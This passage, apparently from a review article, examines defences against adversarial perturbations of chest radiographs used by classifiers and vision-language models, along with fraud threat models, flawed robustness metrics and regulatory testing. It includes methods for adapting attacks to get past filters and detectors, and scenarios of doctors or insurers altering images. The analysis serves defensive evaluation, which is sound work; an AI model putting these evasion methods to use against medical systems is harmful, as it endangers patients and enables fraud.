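The method can also correct only faults specified in advance. It would match an unspecified fault, such as a checkerboard, either to "normal" and leave it uncorrected, or to another fault and apply the wrong correction. It could also mistake unusual anatomy in a clean image for a fault, so a hospital would have to check the method on clean images too.

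### Filtering, compression and resizing

Software can try to remove a perturbation before the model receives the image. The simplest filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 5 × 5 block around it. This reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise from 10 grey levels to 2. But a grating with two cycles across a 224-pixel image keeps 99.7% of its contrast, because it hardly changes within five pixels. The filter only blurs the edges of a checkerboard with 32-pixel squares.

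A 5×5 averaging filter can also erase signs of disease. If the edge of a collapsed lung is one pixel wide and 10 levels brighter than its surroundings, the filter blurs it into a band only 2 levels brighter. A median filter, which takes the middle value of each block instead of the average, would remove the edge completely because it fills only 5 of the block's 25 pixels.

Compression and resizing work mainly against fine noise. JPEG removes much of the fine detail in each block of 8 × 8 pixels but largely keeps the block's average brightness, so gradual shading stays mostly intact. The Moiré Attack of Niu and colleagues still worked after compression that stopped most ordinary noise attacks. Shrinking a radiograph from 2,688 to 224 pixels a side weakens fine noise, but it also shrinks a nodule 20 pixels wide to less than 2 pixels.

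Removing gradual shading requires a high-pass filter, which subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image. But a large effusion is also a broad, smooth change in brightness, so the filter would weaken it too.

Rao and colleagues tested pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The defence lowered the AUC of DenseNet-121 on clean radiographs from 0.878 to 0.703. The AUC under PGD was 0.688, so the attack had little further effect. But the adversarially trained network had a higher AUC under a white-box attack (0.807) than the network with pixel deflection had on clean images.

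The attack was also too easy to withstand, because Rao and colleagues computed it on the network without the filter. An attacker who knows about a filter $h$ can include it in the optimisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(h(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

An attacker can average the gradient over many runs if the filter is random, or substitute a smooth approximation if the filter has no useful gradient. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) warns that many defences only hide the gradient and give a false sense of security.

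The same problem affects Rao and colleagues' main proposal, which combines the filter with adversarial training. The combination did better than adversarial training alone at perturbation budgets above 0.03, or about 8 grey levels. However, they attacked the adversarially trained network using its own gradients, but tested the combination on images made to fool an undefended network. The combination's steadier result may therefore only reflect a weaker attack.

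Ghosh and colleagues tested their MedFocusLeak attack against two input defences, Gaussian noise and a learned compression method called ComDefend, and describe it as strongly robust to both. With these defences, the attack scored about 0.51 on Qwen-VL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.75 and 0.68 in their main tests. If the scores are comparable, the defences helped considerably, since a rating of 0.2 to 0.3 means no important detail changed. For GPT-5 and Gemini, they emphasise that the attacked images stayed similar to the originals, which does not show whether the models' answers were still wrong.

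### Detectors

A detector is meant to recognise altered images so that the software can reject them or send them to a person. Some detectors are trained on examples of attacks, while others are trained on normal images and flag anything unusual. Unlike a filter, a detector does not change the images it accepts.

False alarms are the main drawback of detectors that flag altered images. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 radiographs a year and an attacker alters 10 of them. A detector that catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so staff would soon have reason to ignore it.

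An attacker who knows the detector can add it to the objective. Let $D(x)$ be the detector's score for a suspicious image. The attacker then maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

and raises λ until the image passes. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors of altered digits and photographs by adapting the attack's objective in ways like this. The extra condition can make an attack harder or more visible, so a detector still has some value, but a test against an attacker who does not know about it overstates that value.

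Martínez-Martínez and colleagues point out that medical detectors and denoisers offer no protection when they miss a perturbation. For example, a detector trained on PGD noise could easily miss gradual shading. Detectors may be more useful for ordinary artefacts, because scanner faults are not adapted to evade detection.

### Randomised smoothing

The defences described so far can all fail against a better attack. Randomised smoothing guarantees mathematically that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the image and reports the label the classifier gives most often. A small change to the image shifts all the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

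*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a paper from 2019, developed the standard version. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share, the guarantee holds up to a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. $R$ is called the certified radius.

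If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 grey levels, and the label "pneumonia" has a share of at least 0.99, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58, or 148 grey levels. One pixel alone could change by 148 levels without changing the answer, but if all 50,176 pixels change equally, each may change by only 0.66 of a grey level.

The table compares this radius with several perturbations of a 224 × 224 image. The shading is a slow grating blended into mid-grey tissue.

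| Perturbation | Euclidean size | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 100 levels | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| Every pixel changed by 1 level | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Checkerboard, 8 levels lighter and darker | 7.0 | 12 |
| Slow shading, α = 0.1 | 8.0 | 14 |

The guarantee therefore does not cover even a faint checkerboard or mild shading. The model may still give the right answer on such images, but that can only be established by testing. Certifying the checkerboard with the same majority would require noise with a standard deviation of about 770 grey levels, three times the image's full range.

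Using more noisy copies increases the radius only a little. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, a cautious estimate at 99.9% confidence gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, it is 0.95. This limit on the radius explains why the 2019 paper found that certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct label and a large enough radius) falls gradually and then drops suddenly to zero.

The noise also lowers accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which puts a noise-removing network before an existing classifier, reports ImageNet results for the original method. With a ResNet-34, certified accuracy was 50% at a radius of 0.25, 33% at 1.0 and 22% at 1.5. Noise of 64 grey levels would be a particular problem on radiographs, where a faint opacity may differ from its surroundings by only 10 levels. A classifier that labels every chest image normal would have the largest possible radius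 on every image, so a radius is of little use without the certified accuracy.

Vision-language models make certification harder. If a model classifies images by matching them to captions, each new set of captions creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate. A model that writes text can phrase the same finding in many ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore use another program to sort the answers into categories before counting them. Their guarantee holds only if that program's error rate stays below a known limit. In radiology, the program would have to reliably separate "small effusion" from "no effusion". They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies can be enough with little loss, which matters when a large model must write an answer for each copy.

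Pramana and colleagues added randomised smoothing to their medical model, but their 84.45% accuracy was measured under PGD attack and is not certified, so a stronger attack could lower it.

### Signing the file

Hospitals can also protect the image itself with digital signatures, which the DICOM standard supports. When the scanner creates a file, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the pixel values and other chosen parts of the file, then signs the hash with a secret key. The receiving software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed even one pixel by one grey level.

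A digital signature catches checkerboard patterns, PGD noise and inserted tumours equally well, however faint they are, and doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Encrypted transfer between machines that verify each other's identity adds protection, but only while the file is moving, whereas the signature still works after years in an archive.

Signing images requires the hospital to manage keys. Harmless changes such as lossy compression also break the signature, so the software that makes them has to sign the new version. Verifying the original file doesn't help if an attacker can alter the small 8-bit image it is converted to, so verification, conversion and the model need to run within the same protected system.

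A phone photograph of a radiograph has no signature from the scanner, and an attacker who controls the scanner or its key can sign an altered image. Signatures also do not protect against artefacts that arise before signing, such as aliased grid lines, detector noise or uneven exposure, because they show only that nobody has changed the file since.

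## What the test results say about clinical reliability

A wrong label harms a patient only if someone acts on it. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* warns that altered predictions could delay treatment, lead doctors to give the wrong medicine and, at worst, cause deaths. Its experiments, which changed one or a few pixels of each image, measured only the predictions. Nearly all the experiments described so far did the same, so any harm to patients is inferred from the predictions.

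The harm from an error depends on how the model is used. If a model decides which radiographs a radiologist reads first, missing a collapsed lung delays the diagnosis. If it gives a second opinion, the radiologist can overrule it. If it works alone, no one checks for the error before it affects the patient. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its first approval of an image-reading algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) report in *CheXthought* that by early 2026 the FDA had cleared more than 35 AI devices for chest radiographs, though a cleared device does not necessarily work without a radiologist.

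### Who could alter an image, and why

Most of the potential attackers Finlayson and colleagues describe handle the image as part of their job. The first three rows of the table come from scenarios that Finlayson and colleagues label hypothetical. The last row reflects a concern in *Jekyll* (2021) that healthcare security is too weak to protect the integrity of medical data.

| Who alters the image | Where | Purpose |
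|---|---|---|
| Doctor paid per procedure | before an insurer's model reads it | to justify a procedure |
| Insurer | before a model that decides on coverage reads it | to make mild disease look absent |
| Company testing a drug | before software measures the tumours | to make the drug look effective |
| Outsider who has broken into a hospital's network | in the archive or during transfer | fraud or sabotage |

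Finlayson and colleagues base the doctor's scenario on a real case, in which a Florida court sentenced a dermatologist to 22 years in prison after he performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. He did not need to fool a model, but in the scenario insurers respond to such cases by requiring a model to confirm from the image that surgery is necessary. This would give a dishonest doctor a reason to attack the model. Chest radiographs could create the same incentive, because a positive finding often justifies a CT scan, a biopsy or an operation, all of which pay more.

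A dishonest doctor could also submit a sick patient's image under a healthy patient's name. Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. A faint perturbation would pass both checks because it leaves the patient's anatomy recognisable. This is a good argument only if insurers make such checks. If they don't, swapping images is easier and requires no machine learning.

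### What the attacker would need

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest radiograph classifiers from 2018 to 2021. All 16 included a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights, and only five also tested an attacker with less access. A doctor who sends images to an insurer's model would not normally have its weights. Ghamizi and colleagues call access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic. That seems right for an outsider and a privately built model, but less so for an employee, or for a hospital that uses a model with public weights, such as MedGemma.

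The other attacks described earlier use a similar surrogate model, the target model's similarity or token scores, or many trial runs instead of the target's weights. Accidental artefacts occur without anyone having access to the model.

Finlayson and colleagues used both kinds of access to attack a classifier that separated pneumothorax from "no finding" in ChestX-ray14. The classifier was 94.9% accurate on unaltered images. PGD with a budget of 0.02 reduced its accuracy to 0% when using the classifier's own gradients, and to 15.1% when using those of a second network with the same architecture. They argue that real attackers could often find such a surrogate, because developers tend to adapt the same few ImageNet networks and publish which one they used. The transfer tests by Bortsova and colleagues support this for radiograph networks that share ImageNet pre-training, but less similar surrogates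 did much less damage.

They also added a visible patch to each radiograph. An optimised patch reduced accuracy to 0% in the white-box test and 9.7% in the transfer test. As a control, they used patches cut from the images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class. With these patches, accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Accuracy could stay high despite this drop if most of the test images showed no pneumothorax, because a classifier that nearly always predicts "no finding" would then be right most of the time.

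### Fraud or accident?

Fraud is a serious concern because of the money involved and the way hospitals work. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expect any weakness to last for years because hospital software is slow to change. In 2013, most American hospitals still coded diseases with a system published in 1978, although its successor had been available since 1990. An attacker could also choose borderline images on which experts already disagree, so a review would prove nothing.

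But the fraud figures also count against the argument. People already steal very large sums by billing for the wrong diagnosis or procedure, without using adversarial attacks. Optimised attacks become attractive only if payment depends on a model's reading of an image and cruder methods stop working. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues thought the first condition was almost inevitable, but they based this on a forecast.

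There is little evidence of real attacks. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (March 2019) wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". That statement is more than seven years old and was not only about medicine. A successful fraud might leave no record, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

Artefacts, by contrast, certainly occur. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 radiographs a year and 2% have a noticeable artefact. If the artefact lowers the model's accuracy on those images by 6 percentage points, as weak artefacts did on average in the test by Cheng and colleagues, the model makes about 120 extra errors a year. An intruder who alters ten radiographs causes at most ten. The 2% is invented, but artefacts would have to be very rare for the intruder to cause more errors.

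However, a simple count of errors doesn't reflect an attacker's ability to choose the victim and the error. Ten cancers hidden by an attacker may do more harm than 120 errors of mixed importance. A dishonest clinic might also alter every image it submits, as the dermatologist's 3,000 procedures suggest. A hospital choosing a model to help read its radiographs therefore probably has more to fear from artefacts than from attacks, but an insurer that pays according to a model's output has good reason to worry about fraud.

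Defences against attacks can also cause extra mistakes on ordinary images, and Finlayson and colleagues ask how a hospital should weigh those mistakes against the protection. In tests by Mouton and colleagues, the smallest loss of accuracy from adversarial training was about 2 points. At the hospital in the example, that loss would mean 2,000 more errors a year, far more than the intruder could cause. Protection that doesn't change the model, such as signing the file, avoids these extra errors.

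### Why robustness rankings change

A hospital would find it hard to pick the most robust classifier from published tests. Ghamizi and colleagues compared seven networks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest (160,000 images). Six were DenseNet-121 networks trained on different datasets, and the seventh was a ResNet-50. Each had outputs for 18 findings. The main attack was PGD, run for 25 steps on 5,120 images from each dataset, and it could change each pixel by at most one grey level.

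Because one radiograph can show several diseases, they replaced ordinary accuracy with a score based on the $k$ most likely findings:

$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap P_k|}{k}$$

$T_k$ is the set of $k$ findings that rank highest in the labels, and $P_k$ is the set of $k$ findings that rank highest in the model's output. If the top three findings are effusion, atelectasis and oedema in the labels, and effusion, atelectasis and pneumonia in the model's output, the score for $k=3$ is two-thirds because two of the three findings match.

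The table gives the DenseNet-121 scores in percent when the attack used each network's own gradients.

| Training data | ChestX-ray14, $k$ = 1 | CheXpert, $k$ = 1 | PadChest, $k$ = 1 | ChestX-ray14, $k$ = 3 | CheXpert, $k$ = 3 | PadChest, $k$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8 | 34.4 | 3.3 | 21.4 | 43.0 | 13.9 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 34.9 | 22.7 | 53.6 |
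| MIMIC-CXR | 8.2 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 27.9 | 40.8 | 49.3 |
| RSNA (a smaller collection) | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 21.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| First three combined | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 37.7 |

The network trained on ChestX-ray14 ranks first on CheXpert images with both $k=1$ and $k=3$, but on PadChest images it ranks fifth with $k=1$ and last with $k=3$. Which architecture does better can also depend on $k$. When Ghamizi and colleagues trained both architectures on the combined data and tested them on CheXpert images, DenseNet-121 did better with $k=1$ and ResNet-50 with $k=3$.

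These scores do not show how much the attack lowered performance, because the tables omit the scores on unattacked images. The network trained on ChestX-ray14 averaged 15.4% on that collection with $k=1$, against 1.4% for the one trained on CheXpert, and Ghamizi and colleagues call the first ten times more robust. But each network's score was almost the same whichever network supplied the gradients. The one trained on combined data scored higher under an attack made for it (4.8%) than under attacks made for the others (2.3% to 2.5%), whereas an effective attack should lower the score most on the network it was made for. Much of the tenfold difference may therefore have existed before the attack.

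Ties add to the problem. If a radiograph has only one labelled finding, the other 17 all have the value zero, and Ghamizi and colleagues do not specify which two of them complete the top three. A model's score can therefore depend on how the software orders the tied findings.

Accounting for which diseases occur together changes the ranking again. Atelectasis and infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) often appear on the same radiograph, so Ghamizi and colleagues consider confusing them less serious than confusing two findings that rarely occur together. They aimed an attack at the unlikely combinations, and the top-label score of the network trained on ChestX-ray14 fell from 13.8% to about 3%. Their measure of this risk did not correlate with any of the usual error measures. The measure is only a rough guide to harm, because two diseases that rarely occur together may still need similar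 treatment. It also does not single out the error that may matter most, calling a sick patient healthy.

Under the same attack, the network trained on RSNA had the lowest top-label score, at zero, but also the smallest mean squared error, which measured how far its outputs moved. A network that was already wrong before the attack and hardly reacted to it would produce both results. This network may never have learned some of the 18 findings, because every network had an output for each finding, including any that its training data did not label.

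Some of these errors may not be errors, because radiologists disagree about the labels. Sharma and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among the 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries who read chest radiographs for *CheXthought*. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.90 for pleural effusion, but only 0.44 for lung opacity and 0.30 for pneumonia. An attack that hides a pneumothorax has therefore almost certainly caused an error, while one that removes a pneumonia label may have moved the model from one defensible reading to another. Many of the perturbation tests on vision-language models used pneumonia.

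### A model that never changes its answer

A model can give stable answers without being accurate. Suppose two models check 100 radiographs for an effusion, and 50 of the radiographs show one. The first model always answers "yes", so its answers stay the same when the images are perturbed, but it is right on only 50 of them. The second uses the image, so its answers can change.

| | Always answers "yes" | Uses the image |
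|---|---|---|
| Correct before the perturbation | 50 | 84 |
| Answers that flip | 0 | 12 |
| Correct answers that become wrong | 0 of 50 | 10 of 84 |
| Correct after the perturbation | 50 | 76 |

The first model is useless, even though its flip rate and attack success rate are zero at every perturbation strength. The second looks fragile on both measures but is right far more often under attack. If every patient in the test had an effusion, the first model would be 100% accurate as well as perfectly stable.

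In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-Med always answered "yes". It therefore scored 100% on 80 radiographs that all showed the finding in question, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. A version of MedGemma that received only the question scored 91.8% on a larger set of the same kind. On questions with more balanced answers, this version did no better than chance.

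Swapping the radiograph is a better test than perturbing it. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the opposite-label swap described earlier with a swap for another patient's radiograph that had the same label for the finding. A model that uses the image should change its answer much more often after the opposite-label swap. The difference between the two rates, taken over the answers that were right originally, equals

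$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

for the replacement images. It is zero for any model that gives a constant answer, whatever the mix of patients.

Gemma 4 26B, a general model from Google, changed 54% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap and 22% after the same-label swap, so it responded to something related to the label. Mistral Small 4, a larger general model, changed 15% and 14%. Its answers depended on the image but did not follow the finding, so a model that changes its answers is not necessarily recognising the disease. Even a large gap between the two rates leaves some doubt, because the swapped radiographs differ in more than the disease. Patients with a collapsed lung, for example, may be more likely to have a chest tube, which a model could learn to recognise instead.

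The study also shows why accuracy under very strong noise means little. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with pure noise or a photograph of a cat, the vision-language models that normally used the image answered "no" to every question about a finding that they didn't refuse, so their accuracy equalled the share of those questions whose correct answer was "no". Gemma refused 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about the cat, most often with the explanation that the picture showed no chest, but only 840 of those about noise.

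### Hiding the evidence

In a different test, for *CheXthought*, Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region of chest radiographs that showed a finding and counted how often a model still reported it. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 47.4% of cases, and Qwen3-VL 8B in 19.6%. They also trained a version of Qwen on radiologists' spoken reasoning and the places the radiologists pointed to, and it did so in only 4%. When asked to interpret an X-ray but given no image, every model still described some disease.

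A model may seldom report disease after the diseased region disappears simply because it seldom reports disease at all. On two other collections, the untrained Qwen model was right on only 4.3% of the radiographs with disease. The trained version was right on 54.3%, so its 4% rate of reporting disease after the region disappears is more convincing. The figures for single findings are imprecise. For example, MedGemma's 71.4% for pneumonia could be five images out of seven.

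A persistent answer also does not always mean that the model invented the finding, because signs of disease often extend beyond the marked region. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test and included two radiologists, who had to judge from whatever remained visible. When a black box covered the marked region, the radiologists changed 38% and 13% of the correct answers, and three vision-language models that used the image changed between 21% and 28% on the same radiographs. One of the radiologists judged that only half of the boxes covered the finding's main location. Given the radiologists' results, a model that persists nearly half the time is not obviously worse than a person, but the 47.4% comes from different images and needs its own human comparison.

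### Unaltered images that cause failures

A model can fail on images of unusual anatomy even without an artefact or an attacker. For *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys and a heart on the right side of the chest, and matched them with 100 images of typical anatomy. They then asked 25 vision-language models simple questions about the images, such as how many kidneys were visible.

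| Model (2025) or readers | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Mean of 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

The models mostly gave the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. For patients with a single fused kidney, they reported two kidneys in 96% of cases. Such a model may give the same wrong answer however much noise a tester adds, and it would then count as robust in a perturbation study.

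Gemma and MedGemma share an architecture, so comparing them gives some idea of what medical training adds. MedGemma was 26 points more accurate on typical anatomy but 4 points less accurate on rare anatomy. The medical training seems to have taught it what typical anatomy looks like, which does not help when the anatomy is rare.

The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 25.9% on rare anatomy, barely above the 25.0% scored by the smallest, with 2 billion. Telling the models that rare variants were possible raised the scores of most of those tested by 4 to 14 points. When Mayer and colleagues offered "unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images, slightly less often than for the typical ones.

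Each of these conditions is rare but not negligible. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, so a hospital that scans 50,000 abdomens a year would see roughly 100 cases. The benchmark has only 100 rare images across seven types of imaging, which is too few to show much about chest radiographs in particular, but it is good evidence that a model can fail badly on a clear image.

### Would a doctor catch the error?

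In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, radiologists who read the images themselves did better than current models. On 200 radiographs, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The two radiologists gave the same answer on only 81% of the images. If a radiologist's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the radiologist would be right on more than 80% of the images that the model got wrong. In practice both are more likely to fail on difficult images, so radiologists probably catch fewer of the model's mistakes than that.

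A model's confidence gives a doctor little help in deciding whether to trust its answer. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98%, so a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a radiologist would miss many errors. Among correct answers about marked findings, the models that used the image were on average less confident when the answer depended on the marked region than when it did not.

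Warnings about image quality are also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues blurred 300 radiographs, and MedGemma 1.5 mentioned the poor quality for 20% of them. The original Qwen model and the two Qwen-based models trained on radiologists' reasoning mentioned it every time. Radiologists expressed uncertainty in 84% of their readings of poor images and 44% of their readings of good ones.

Doctors can find faults in a model's explanation when they look for them. Three radiologists rated explanations of 300 radiographs from 1 to 5 without knowing who had produced them. The average scores for factual accuracy were 4.88 for human explanations, 4.19 for GPT-5.2's and 3.83 for Claude Opus 4.5's. Finding the cause of an error is harder. Two of Lotfinia and colleagues' radiologists independently classified 22 answers, nearly all of them wrong, by likely cause, and they agreed on only seven.

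Neither study shows how often a busy radiologist accepts a wrong answer from the model. Measuring this would require showing radiologists the same images with correct output, wrong output and no output, then comparing their final diagnoses. A radiologist who sees "no pneumothorax" before looking at the image may search less carefully than one who starts without an answer. Measuring radiologists' accuracy only without the model's output would miss this effect.

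### Robustness in regulatory review

Finlayson, Bowers and Ito suggested in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that regulators should assess resilience to attacks when they review medical devices that use machine learning. In the earlier paper, Finlayson and colleagues compared the handling of images with that of blood and tissue samples, which American laboratories must handle under federal rules. Under similar rules for images, a scanner might store a hash of each image as soon as the image is created, and an independent organisation might run the model so that neither the doctor nor the insurer could alter its input.

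If regulators required robustness testing, the choice of test would matter as much as the requirement. A regulator that set only a maximum flip rate would approve a model that answers "yes" for every patient, because its answers never change. A regulator that set a minimum accuracy under attack would need to specify the attacker's access, the images and the scoring method. Otherwise, a manufacturer could choose the combination in which its model ranks first. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend reporting a test of whether the model uses the image, alongside its accuracy and confidence. Their swap test needs only labelled radiographs. Mayer and colleagues argue that nobody should use a vision-language model for diagnosis before testing it on rare anatomy. Both tests use unaltered images, so a manufacturer could run them before deciding whether the model is good enough to justify testing it under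 attack.
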